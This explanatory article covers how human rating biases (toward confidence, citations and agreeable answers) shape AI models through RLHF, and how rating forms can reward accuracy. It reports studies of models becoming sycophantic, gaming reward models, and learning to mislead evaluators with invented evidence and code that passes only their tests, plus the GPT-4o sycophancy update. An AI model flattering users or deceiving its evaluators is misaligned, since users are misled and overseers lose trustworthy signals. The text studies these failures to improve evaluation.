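# How Human Raters Can Reward Accuracy, Calibration and Range of Perspectives in AI Answers

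## How human ratings shape AI models

Human raters follow written instructions to score or compare the answers that AI models give. Some are crowd workers who spend two minutes on a sentence, while others are physicians or lawyers who spend hours on a single task. The companies that build the models use these ratings to train them and to evaluate the trained models. The ratings influence whether a model corrects a user's mistake or goes along with it, and how sure it sounds. An answer's epistemic quality, meaning how well it helps the reader believe what is true, is what matters to the reader.

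Developers need human judgments because a language model that has only learned to predict text does not yet answer questions well. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example. A model at that stage was asked to complete a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It named George W. Bush, then continued with executive orders, gambling law and calendar trivia. A model with further training gave only the name and his dates in office. Developers call this further training post-training, and human ratings are one of its main inputs.

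### From a rating to a model's behaviour

A prompt might contain a mistake, such as "The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, so what other buildings can astronauts see from there?" The model writes two answers. Answer A accepts the premise and names other large structures. Answer B explains that nobody on the Moon can see the wall, or any other building, with the naked eye.

A rater judges the two answers, A and B, either by scoring each from 1 to 5 or by saying which is better and by how much. Lambert reports that developers usually train on comparisons. Some early projects asked for the strength of the preference on an eight-point scale, which doesn't allow ties, and then recorded only which answer won. This discards much of what the rater knew. If one rater chose B because A was false and another chose B because it was shorter, their records are identical. Comparisons are also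 relative, so when both answers are wrong, the less wrong one still wins.

The developer next uses many thousands of these comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that predicts human ratings. It is usually a language model itself, adapted to give out a single number for any answer. The standard recipe, the Bradley-Terry model, ties the numbers to the raters' choices:

P(B beats A) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(A) − r(B)))

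Here r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for answers A and B. If raters choose B three times out of four, B's score ends up about 1.1 above A's, because the odds are 3 to 1 and the natural logarithm of 3 is about 1.1.

The next step is reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method of training. The original model writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the original model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from where it started. The reward model stands in for the human raters, including on prompts that no rater ever saw. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

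Finally, people judge the finished model, often by comparing its answers with those of another model. Arena, a public website, lets users do this without knowing which model wrote which answer. If these judges share the leanings of the raters who supplied the training data, they will favor answers that reflect those leanings, and the comparison won't expose them.

### Why a small, steady bias grows

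Random rating errors that are equally likely to favor either answer do limited harm, because they shrink the gap between the two scores without changing which answer is ahead. When raters have a consistent bias, training pushes the model in the direction of that bias. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how this happens with sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse what the user seems to believe even when it is false.

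In their idealised account, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β × r), where r is the answer's reward and β is how strongly the developer optimises for reward, and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the untrained model accepts the Great Wall premise half the time, and raters choose the accepting answer 55 percent of the time. That answer's reward is then only 0.2 higher than the alternative's. With β at 1, the trained model accepts the premise 55 percent of the time, the same rate at which raters chose it. With β at 5 it does so 73 percent of the time, and with β at 10, 88 percent, even though the raters are no more biased than before.

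Best-of-N selection skips the training step and gives a similar result. The developer has the model write several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. If half of all answers accept the premise, and those answers always score slightly higher than the rest, the highest-scoring of four answers will accept it 94 percent of the time. The size of the gap in scores hardly matters, because the developer keeps the top answer however small its lead.

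Shapira and colleagues also tested some publicly available reward models. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief, and had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts, the endorsing answers scored higher on average. Best-of-N selection, which picks the highest-scoring of N answers, made endorsement more common on those prompts as N rose, and rarer on the rest. Optimisation will therefore strengthen a lean towards correction as readily as a lean towards endorsement, which is the main reason to care about what raters reward.

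The theory is limited because it assumes unlimited data and exact optimisation. Even if most raters prefer answers that agree with the user, the reward may not be higher for those answers, because a few very strong preferences for correcting a mistake can outweigh many mild preferences for agreeing with it. The effect is also small when the original model already gives nearly the same answer whatever the user believes.

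Lambert describes the wider problem as over-optimisation, in which the reward score keeps climbing while the quality people care about levels off and then falls. In an early experiment he recounts, researchers split a set of human comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised against one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other. This check catches quirks of one reward model but would miss a bias common to all the raters, because both halves would contain it.

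In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, made it extremely sycophantic. When a user said he felt like both a god and a prophet, it called this "incredibly powerful". Lambert attributes the sycophancy to preference data, which can put too much weight on sounding supportive or confident and too little on being accurate or suitably unsure.

### Rating and review

People who judge AI answers do two rather different jobs, and job adverts often blur them. Rating means giving many quick scores, while review means reading a whole piece of work, checking what needs checking, deciding whether it passes, and explaining why.

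In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked 475 people to judge whether single sentences written by Gemini models were accurate. The participants were recruited online, were not selected for skill at fact-checking, and could search the web. They averaged about 25 ratings an hour, or a little under two and a half minutes each, and their individual verdicts were right 75.1 percent of the time.

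Review looks more like what a senior colleague does. Al Bayan's *الراتب 1000 دولار في الساعة.. لماذا يخشى أصحاب هذه الوظائف من المستقبل؟*, an Arabic-language report on the trade, describes a law professor who goes through a model's memo as he would a junior lawyer's. Adjudicators, who make the final decision when raters disagree, also do review work.

Training a reward model takes many judgments, which is why raters give scores instead of writing a few careful essays. But a quick score doesn't include the rater's reasons, and a rater with two minutes will tend to judge what can be noticed in two minutes. Time limits can also turn careful evaluation into quick scoring without anyone saying so. A communications specialist interviewed in Bianet's *Humans in the machine* described a client that slashed the time for each task and withheld pay when she ran over. Her title and instructions may have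 stayed the same, but she no longer had time to make a reasoned decision.

### Accuracy, calibration and range of perspectives

Epistemic quality has three parts here, and each needs its own kind of check.

An answer is accurate if its claims are true. One that dates the fall of the Berlin Wall to 1991 instead of 1989 is inaccurate on that point. Longer answers mix true and false claims, so a single accuracy score for a whole page can hide which claims are false. Jain and colleagues had people judge one sentence at a time, partly because this made it easier to collect good gold labels, which are judgments made with extra care and used as the correct answers when checking raters.

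A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often its claims turn out to be true. If it says "I'm 90 percent sure" about a hundred different claims, around ninety of them should be true. If only sixty are, the model is overconfident, even though most of its claims were right. One answer can rarely show whether a model is calibrated, because even a perfectly calibrated model will sometimes be wrong about a claim it made with 90 percent confidence. But a rater looking at a single answer can check whether the evidence justifies the stated confidence.

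Range of perspectives is how many seriously held positions on a contested question an answer presents fairly. A good answer to the question of whether voting should be compulsory would include the argument that compulsion raises turnout and makes representation more equal, as well as the argument that citizens have a right to stay at home, each in terms its supporters would recognise. An answer could leave out the second argument and still contain no false sentences. The requirement doesn't apply to the Great Wall example, where presenting "the wall is visible" as one view among several would be inaccurate.

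### Two senses of agreement

The word "agreement" is confusing in this field because it can mean either that an answer's conclusion matches what the rater already believes or that different raters give the same answer the same score. Both kinds of agreement can occur when the answer is wrong. For example, five raters who all believe the Great Wall myth will choose the answer that accepts it.

Rewarding agreement with the rater trains a model to reproduce its raters' beliefs. When those beliefs are true, the model looks accurate, so the problem is hidden on easy questions and appears on those that people commonly get wrong. This differs from sycophancy towards the user, although the two coincide when the rater wrote the prompt. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that models become more sycophantic when raters judge answers to their own prompts than when someone else does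 the rating. Lambert points out that the two roles are hard to separate in a long conversation, because the person typing has to choose an answer before the conversation can continue.

A manager can measure agreement between raters without knowing the truth, which makes it more tempting to reward. When Jain and colleagues took the majority verdict on each sentence, with five or six ratings apiece, accuracy rose from 75.1 to 80.6 percent, because different raters' mistakes partly cancelled out. The majority was still wrong on nearly one sentence in five. A scheme that paid raters for matching the majority would have paid for the wrong verdict on those sentences and docked the pay of raters who had looked up the right answer.

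Paying raters for agreeing with one another changes what they report. A fact-checker who knows that the Great Wall of China is not visible from the Moon, but expects most of her colleagues to think it is, earns more by repeating the myth. On contested questions, high agreement may just mean that the raters come from similar backgrounds. Agreement is evidence that scores are reliable, meaning consistent, but much weaker evidence that they are valid, meaning that they closely track the quality they are meant to measure.

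### Who does the rating now

Crowd workers comparing pairs of answers are no longer most of the system, partly because of cost. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a single human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while an AI model's costs less than a cent. He recommends that newcomers start with AI graders and expects larger projects to add people later. His rule of thumb is that human data is noisy with little bias, while AI data has little noise and more bias. If that is right, AI graders' errors are more dangerous, because training amplifies consistent bias. But the rule seems to understate the bias in human ratings, since Lambert himself lists sycophancy and a preference for long answers among their faults.

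Meanwhile, the work people do to train AI has shifted towards tasks that need expertise. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor, a company that sells training data to AI developers, pays 30,000 contractors more than 4 million US dollars a day. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish report that draws on Mercor's own figures, says the average AI trainer earns 31 dollars an hour and licensed professionals earn 75 to 200. The professionals write medical cases, legal questions and mathematical problems hard enough to make the model fail, then correct its answers.

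Raters also write rubrics, which are checklists of what a good answer must contain. Katya (a pseudonym), a contractor, describes the work in 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), the Chinese version of an investigation by The Verge and New York Magazine. She and several hundred others invented questions that a user might ask, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed in detail what made it ideal. Each task took hours and was then reviewed by another worker. According to the article, developers pay professionals to write rubrics because a computer can't test whether a financial analysis is good the way it can test whether code runs.

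An AI grader can then apply the checklist to thousands of answers, and its score can replace the reward model. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a small model this way on prompts that each had about seven yes-or-no criteria curated by experts. The average score on 81 held-back prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795, and the AI grading cost about 12 dollars. This gain is modest and may be overstated, because the researchers used those same prompts to pick the best of ten versions and measured improvement with the same score the model was trained to raise.

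Some developers also have AI models write the checklist instead of people. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), AI models wrote 7 to 20 weighted items per question from a reference answer, because checklists written by people were scarce in medicine and science. The resulting checklists need to be checked for defects. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026), from researchers at Meta, lists the common ones: criteria that miss something important, combine separate qualities, repeat one another, or reward the worse answer. An AI grader can also misapply a sound checklist. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the term "vacuous credit" for cases where the grader gives a high score for information that the answer does not contain.

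Apart from setting the standard, people are mostly left with the cases that the AI grader finds hard. Jain and colleagues tested this division of work with an AI fact-checker that was right on 87.7 percent of 1,918 sentences, well ahead of the human majority. It judged each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of runs that reached the same verdict. On the 280 sentences where that share was 62 percent or lower, the AI was right 60.5 percent of the time and people 71.3 percent. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent, and also showing them the evidence the AI had found, without its verdict, raised it to 91.3 percent. This division works only as long as the AI's confidence is well calibrated, and a stronger fact-checker would leave people fewer and harder sentences. Human raters also supplied the gold labels used to calculate all of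 these percentages.

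## How confidence, style and agreement distort ratings

Training on ratings strengthens any bias that most raters share, so anyone running a rating scheme needs to know what those biases are. The evidence is clearest that people favor answers that sound confident. Researchers have also found that people favor answers with more citations and, when discussing their own lives, models that take their side. These studies drew on quite different groups, so a result for crowd workers may not hold for skilled evaluators, clinicians or ordinary chatbot users.

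### Crowd raters and confident answers

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) examines what a single overall score rewards. The study used 900 article summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, mostly written by language models of the time. One group of crowd workers marked each text for ten kinds of error, such as false claims, repetition or refusing a reasonable request. A different group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important. A regression then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score.

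Refusals lowered crowd workers' overall ratings most. False claims and claims that misrepresented material in the prompt, such as an article to be summarized, lowered them far less. This is probably because a refusal is obvious at a glance, while checking a fact takes work. The workers also agreed with one another less about factual errors (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about refusals (0.94).

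The workers who marked the errors might have been biased too, so the researchers ran a second experiment. They had models write 1,500 texts following instructions hidden from the raters. Some instructions asked for an authoritative tone, as if the writer knew the topic very well, and some for a cautious one, as if the topic were unfamiliar. Others asked for complex or very simple language. The researchers carefully labelled 300 examples for each kind of error themselves to estimate the true error rates.

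Crowd workers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap grew when the text was assertive. They reported more factual errors in cautious texts than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer in the cautious texts, which tended to be shorter and make fewer claims that could be wrong. Crowd workers judged the more accurate texts to be less accurate, apparently because the writer sounded unsure.

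Assertiveness and overall quality scores were strongly correlated (0.68). Hosking and colleagues warn that this doesn't establish that assertiveness raises scores, because better answers may sound more confident. The cautious instruction also raised refusals from 3.5 to 24 percent, which would lower quality scores regardless of tone. The result on missed errors is easier to interpret because the researchers excluded refusals from that comparison.

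The researchers produced the gold labels themselves, knowing what they were testing, and they acknowledge that the labels are not strictly unbiased. The models are also three years old, so the size of the effect today is uncertain. Even so, a rating scheme that collects only an overall score, or relies on crowd workers' unchecked judgments of accuracy, is likely to reward confidence that the evidence doesn't justify.

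Hosking and colleagues also looked for signs that the bias reaches the finished model. They compared Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, with Cohere's Command. When raters gave the two models similar quality scores, Llama 2 sounded more assertive. The researchers call this result preliminary because the models differed in other ways, but it does suggest that a model can score well without sounding as assertive as Llama 2.

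### Skilled evaluators with little time

Even expert, motivated raters have this problem if they can't check the answer in the time allowed. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people were worse at judging models after training than before.

In one study, 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged answers to questions about passages. They saw the passage, two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or word fragments, far more than most people can read in that time. Another ten evaluators, all students with Python programming experience, had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts.

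The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, once with a reward model that had learned from human judgments of the same task and once with a reward model that had learned from votes on Arena. For programming, they rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests, which roughly matched how the students checked programs.

| Training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
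|---|---|---|---|
| Questions: judgments of the same task | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions: votes on Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming: two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three set-ups, so almost all of the extra approval was unearned. When the reward model was trained on the same task, evaluators did worse than chance. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the comparison is fair. Carelessness doesn't explain the change, because question evaluators used their full three minutes with both models, and programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

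Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often had obvious flaws. One started in favor of answer A and ended in favor of answer B. After training, the arguments were consistent and included invented evidence that looked relevant, such as fake statistics. The trained model's incorrect programs were also harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own simple tests. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8 percent of the full set. The earlier model's program passed 58.3 percent of the full set but often failed the evaluator's first test.

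Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious faults in this study's code when they set out to build on it, as they describe in ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. The code cut each passage off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Using GPT-4o's judgments, they estimated that 86 to 88 percent of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model was never given the passage. The model in training therefore usually could not work out the right answer, and the reward model could not recognise it, so there was little to learn except how to sound right.

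They then re-ran the set-up that used Arena votes, this time with full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, whereas it had stayed near 50 in the original. When they restored the shortened passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. This suggests that the original result also depended on the older model or its prompting. They did not repeat the human evaluation or re-run the other two set-ups, but they found that the code had also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

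A version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, *Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans*, includes a reply from Wen's team. They argue that popular training software commonly cuts off long inputs, and that they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. Chandna and colleagues answer that the original paper mentioned neither choice. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and doubt only that this experiment measured how strong that incentive is in normal training.

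The criticism is fair, and the study is now weak evidence about what ordinary RLHF does to a model. But the faults were in the training, so the human judgments are still informative. Skilled people who had the passage and a bonus for correct judgments still accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers when the argument was polished. Similar mistakes are likely when raters get three minutes for a claim that takes fifteen to check, whatever the source of the polish.

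An answer can mislead even if every statement in it is true. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured how much worse people's decisions became after they consulted an AI assistant about products in a marketplace. Before RLHF, unverified claims did about as much damage as paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. After RLHF, paltering did more damage. A rater who only checks whether each sentence is true would miss this, so the form also needs a question about the overall impression an answer leaves.

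### Length, vocabulary and citations

Raters in the Hosking study also gave somewhat higher scores to complex language, but this is harder to call a bias because complexity correlated with quality (0.53). By the researchers' own labels, the complex texts also contained fewer factual errors. Crowd workers didn't notice that difference, but they wrongly thought that complex and assertive texts repeated themselves less.

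The evidence on length is less direct. Hosking and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Kabir and colleagues compared ChatGPT's answers to programming questions with answers written by people. Participants preferred ChatGPT's answers 39 percent of the time, although 52 percent of ChatGPT's answers contained errors, and Kabir's team attributed this preference to the answers' wordy, chatty style. Wen and colleagues cite Singhal and colleagues (2023), who trained a model on a reward learned from votes on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and got longer answers of lower quality. Neither result isolates length, since longer answers usually differ in tone and content too. Layout may also affect ratings, but Hosking's team changed only tone and vocabulary, so their experiment didn't test headings or bullet points.

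In *Search Arena* (2025), users compared answers by AI models that search the web, and answers with more citations tended to win (regression coefficient 0.209, statistically significant). This preference may have been partly justified, because models that took in more search material also cited more sources. Citing Wikipedia, however, counted against an answer. A long list of references doesn't show that the cited pages support the claims, and raters can't tell without opening those pages.

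The effect may be smaller among people who compare answers to scientific questions. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) analysed human votes on SciArena, a site for such comparisons. An increase of one standard deviation in the diversity of an answer's citations raised its win rate by 1.78 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 3.51, so the true effect could be close to zero.

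### Ordinary users and answers that take their side

A crowd worker usually has no stake in the question, but the person who asked it often does, and may hear a correction as criticism. Sharma and colleagues (2023) found early evidence in training data that people's preferences can favor answers that agree with the user even when those answers are no more truthful, according to the summary in Naveed and Fain's *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026). Sharma and colleagues also tested whether such answers fool people, but Wen and colleagues point out that they explicitly told the model to deceive people, so the experiment can't show what ordinary training produces.

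*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that tested users more directly. In one, 804 people read about a dispute in which most people had judged the narrator to be in the wrong, then read an AI answer that either took the narrator's side or agreed with the majority. They rated the answer as if they were the narrator. In the other, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model.

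Participants rated the sycophantic answers about 9 percent higher in quality in both experiments. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. They became more convinced that they were in the right, by 62 percent in the first experiment and 25 percent in the second, and less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Participants only stated their intentions, and nobody followed up to see what they did. The evidence about ratings is still strong, because participants were randomly assigned to the two kinds of answer and the preference appeared with both invented and real conflicts.

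People may prefer a flattering model without thinking it gives better advice. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic AI received 54.6 percent of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. Asking raters which answer they prefer is therefore a poor substitute for asking which is more accurate or more useful.

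Naveed and Fain tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini with different instructions. The objective version put accuracy ahead of agreement, the soft version was sycophantic, the hard version was more so, and the baseline had no special instructions. When a simulated user argued for a wrong answer to a factual question, the objective version was accurate 81.9 percent of the time, the baseline 59.6 percent and the hard sycophantic version 8.7 percent.

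The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to one version of the model. In one study, 200 people discussed contested topics such as a four-day working week, and in another, 198 people used the model for feedback on emails they had written. Participants found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the baseline. But they didn't rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the baseline.

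This fits with Cheng's results better than it first seems to, because both studies compared an already agreeable model with a franker one, and users preferred the agreeable one. Cheng's team set their sycophantic model to endorse users' actions about as often as commercial models already did. Across 11 such models, they found that AI affirmed users' actions 50 percent more often than people did. Naveed and Fain's baseline sided with users' stated views 71.7 percent of the time on one benchmark. Raters therefore risk marking down a franker model for its frankness.

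Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on benchmarks but measured approval in separate conversations, so users may never have seen the objective version correct a factual mistake. That version also gave users little measurable benefit. People's opinions changed about as often with every version, and an AI grader found no significant difference in the quality of the final emails. Users in a live setting might therefore have had little reason to prefer the objective version, other than its greater honesty.

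Some users notice flattery and resent it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) studied online discussions among ChatGPT users and found that about 1.29 percent raised a problem of trust. These users reason that feedback from a model that validates every position carries no information. Others defended the affirming style, including one who wrote as a mental health professional. Because the posts are self-selected, they can't show how common either view is.

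### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's accounts of the sycophantic GPT-4o update show the same preference affecting a company's release process. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* first explained that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2, gave more detail. The update had added a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and fresh data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

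Before OpenAI launched the update, its automated tests looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users, which tracked thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Some expert testers reported that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but they were mostly worried about its tone and style, and nobody formally flagged sycophancy. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because users liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It finished the rollout on April 25 and began withdrawing the update on April 28.

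OpenAI has not published data separating the new signal's effect from that of the other changes, so the episode can't show that the buttons alone caused the problem. It is more useful as an example of how checks before release can fail. The user trial could miss the same problem as the training signal, since both measured whether people liked the answers. Expert testers came closest to noticing, but the company overruled them because their objection was subjective, unlike the approval figures. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before release and to let qualitative concerns block a launch even when the numbers look good.

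### Expectations about the model

A description of a model can shift how people rate it before they read any of its answers. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave 162 online participants a page describing the model they would use. The description was accurate for some, while for others it overstated or understated the model's abilities. Everyone then worked with the model on an image, a job-application message and a set of humorous acronyms.

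Before using the model, participants who expected a stronger one rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, while those who expected a weaker one rated it at 4.79. After three tasks the gap had narrowed but not closed. The quality of the finished work depended on which model people actually used, and how the model was described made no difference. How much their impressions changed depended on whether the model met their expectations and how confident they felt working with it, and had little to do with how well they did.

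Morabito and colleagues conclude that the preference data behind public leaderboards measures raters' expectations at least as much as the models themselves. Their experiment doesn't support a conclusion this strong, because each participant rated one named model. Arena hides the names, which should remove most of the effect of expectations. Still, the result supports a simple precaution for rating schemes, which is to leave out model names, release dates and any hint about which version is newer.

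### What clinicians notice that lay raters miss

The people in Cheng's experiments preferred answers that took their side. Raters who judge answers to other people's questions may instead fail to notice that an answer has taken a side. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 respond to nearly 3,000 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice. The model replied to each post once with no special instructions, once as a close friend, and once as a licensed therapist.

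The researchers separated three things a supportive reply can do: soothe the person, offer another way of seeing the situation, and endorse the person's account of who was to blame. Replies from the "friend" and the "therapist" both soothed more than the default. The friend's replies endorsed the person's account more often and offered fewer alternative views, while the therapist's did the opposite.

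Lay raters nevertheless found the three versions similarly helpful and desirable. When they looked specifically for endorsement, their majority vote identified only 60 percent of the cases that two clinically trained raters had both identified. They agreed with the clinicians on 86 percent of the replies in which the clinicians saw no endorsement, so they mostly erred by missing endorsement. Two AI judges using the same detailed rubric agreed substantially with the clinicians.

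The clinicians can be wrong about what helps a distressed person, and Chi's team did not test whether endorsement led to harm. Warm agreement can look much like ordinary kindness, and telling the two apart seems to take training. Adding a question about endorsement to the rating form would not be enough, because Chi and colleagues asked the lay raters about it directly and the raters still missed two cases in five.

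## Designing the rating form

Raters may miss a problem even when asked about it directly, as the lay raters who missed endorsement did. The form still matters because it largely decides what raters look at before scoring. Suppose someone with a cold asks a chatbot whether to take antibiotics, and it replies: "Colds come from viruses, and antibiotics have no effect on viruses. Most people are better within seven to ten days. If your mucus turns green, though, you'll need a course of antibiotics to clear the infection."

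This invented answer is clear, confident and mostly right, but the last of its four claims is false. Green mucus alone doesn't show that someone needs antibiotics, though many raters will believe it does.

### One overall score or separate questions

A single overall score is quick to give, and it lets raters consider qualities the form's designer didn't think of. But if an answer with a false claim and a slightly abrupt tone gets 4 out of 5, the developer can't tell which flaw the rater marked down.

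Separate questions capture more than a single overall score. In *LLM-RUBRIC*, Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2025) had professional raters score conversations about Microsoft's Azure cloud service for overall satisfaction, from 1 to 4, and answer eight narrower questions on matters such as relevance and citation quality. They then trained a small model to predict each rater's overall score from an AI grader's answers to the same questions. Predictions that used only the AI grader's overall score were poor even after they were adjusted to each rater. Adding the eight narrower answers brought the typical error below half a point, about half that of the AI grader's unadjusted scores.

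Raters don't judge each criterion independently, however. Partly as an attention check, Hosking and colleagues showed raters pairs of answers from the same model, one of which the model had written for a different prompt. Raters scored the mismatched answer lower more than 97 percent of the time, so nearly all of them were paying attention. They rightly marked it down for relevance, and their judgments of repetition, refusal and formatting didn't change. But they also rated it less factual and more self-contradictory, although a guide to pruning roses is just as accurate under an unrelated question.

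This is a halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression influences scores for separate qualities. It appeared even though the researchers had told raters to look facts up, to judge accuracy regardless of the prompt, and to pass a correct but irrelevant answer on factuality. Some raters may simply have treated an answer to the wrong question as a wrong answer. Hosking's team suspects that first impressions affected the later judgments, and suggests that more precise instructions, more examples and trained raters would help, but did not test these changes. It is safer to give the accuracy check to people who never score the whole answer, since they have less of an overall impression to influence them.

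### Scores or comparisons

The usual argument for comparisons, given in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), is that picking the better of two answers is easier than rating one on a scale, so raters agree more often. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five experts judged the look of images. All five made the same choice on 42.4 percent of pairs but gave identical scores to only 5.7 percent of images.

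Much of that gap arises because a comparison had three possible outcomes and a score had five. When the researchers converted the scores into wins, losses and ties on the same 612 pairs, at least four of the five experts agreed on 52.7 percent of pairs, compared with 65.6 percent for direct comparisons. Direct comparisons still had an advantage, but it may be different for text.

A comparison between two answers doesn't show when both are wrong, so one compromise is to show them side by side and collect a separate score for each. Hosking and colleagues did this because earlier research had found that raters agreed most when they saw several answers together but scored each separately. They showed only two answers at a time because they expected five to tire raters.

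### Whole answers or single claims

For *CQA-Eval*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) hired six physicians to judge 300 answers to patients' questions. Doctors wrote a third of the answers, and two AI models wrote the rest. The physicians judged some answers as a whole and others one sentence at a time, with the full answer in view. The researchers combined the sentence scores in two ways, so the last column below gives a pair of values.

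| Quality | Agreement on whole answers | Agreement on sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90, 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32, 0.29 |
| Warning about risks | 0.24 | 0.43, 0.27 |

A rater can check whether one sentence is true without thinking much about the others, but has to read the whole answer to judge its relevance or notice a missing warning. The form should therefore ask raters to judge accuracy in small units and relevance across the whole answer. *LongEval* (2023) had already found that raters of long summaries agreed more when they judged short pieces. Agreement between raters, including the physicians, doesn't show that they were right.

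Raters took about 460 seconds to judge an answer sentence by sentence, against 239 to judge it as a whole. To save time, Bologna and colleagues tried scoring only three sentences from each answer, and the results correlated above 0.8 with those from six. Three sentences are enough for comparing two models over hundreds of answers, but not for deciding whether one answer is safe to show a patient. If an eight-sentence answer contains one false sentence, a random three will miss it five times in eight.

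Sentences are also a rough substitute for claims, because one sentence can contain several. The first sentence of the cold answer contains two claims, and a rater who finds one true and the other false can't give the sentence a correct score.

### Anchors and the order of questions

An anchor is a written description of what a scale point means, such as "2: contains a false claim that a reader might act on". Without anchors, one rater may give a 3 to an average answer, while another gives it to an answer with one serious mistake. Anchors don't entirely remove this problem. Hashemi and colleagues gave most scale points a written meaning, but their 24 professional raters still distributed their overall scores very differently. Each rater should therefore score a similar mix of answers from every model, so that a strict rater doesn't lower one model's average more than another's.

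A rating scale with fewer points may also help. Bologna and colleagues merged "agree" with "partially agree", and merged the two kinds of disagreement, because the finer distinctions added variation without adding value. Their physicians could also open a codebook of definitions and real examples at any time.

The order and layout of questions change the results even when the wording stays the same. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 online workers to five layouts of the same task, marking 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. When both labels were on one screen and workers ticked whichever applied, they marked 26.8 percent as hate speech and 51.6 percent as offensive, the lowest rates of any layout. Workers who went through all their tweets for hate speech and then again for offensive language marked 33.5 and 54.4 percent.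 Reversing the order gave 31.8 percent for hate speech and 59.0 percent for offensive language. Workers applied each label less often when its question came second, possibly because of fatigue.

These were tweets, not AI answers, and survey research suggests that order affects questions of opinion more than questions of fact. Even so, a "tick all that apply" list of errors is a poor design, because a rater can skip an item without considering it. Asking for a separate yes or no on each item at least makes the rater decide.

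Earlier questions also affect the overall score. Hosking and colleagues found that overall scores from people who had just checked for specific errors tracked nearly every kind of error more closely than scores from people who hadn't. The overall score should come last if it is supposed to reflect accuracy, but a developer who wants to know how an ordinary user would react should collect it from people who haven't checked for errors.

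Changing the rating form can change the ratings, and that difference can be mistaken for a change in the model. For this reason, *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026), which studies AI graders alongside human ones, treats layout as part of the measuring instrument. A rating scheme should record which version of the form produced each rating and use the same version throughout a comparison.

### "Cannot tell" and more than one defensible score

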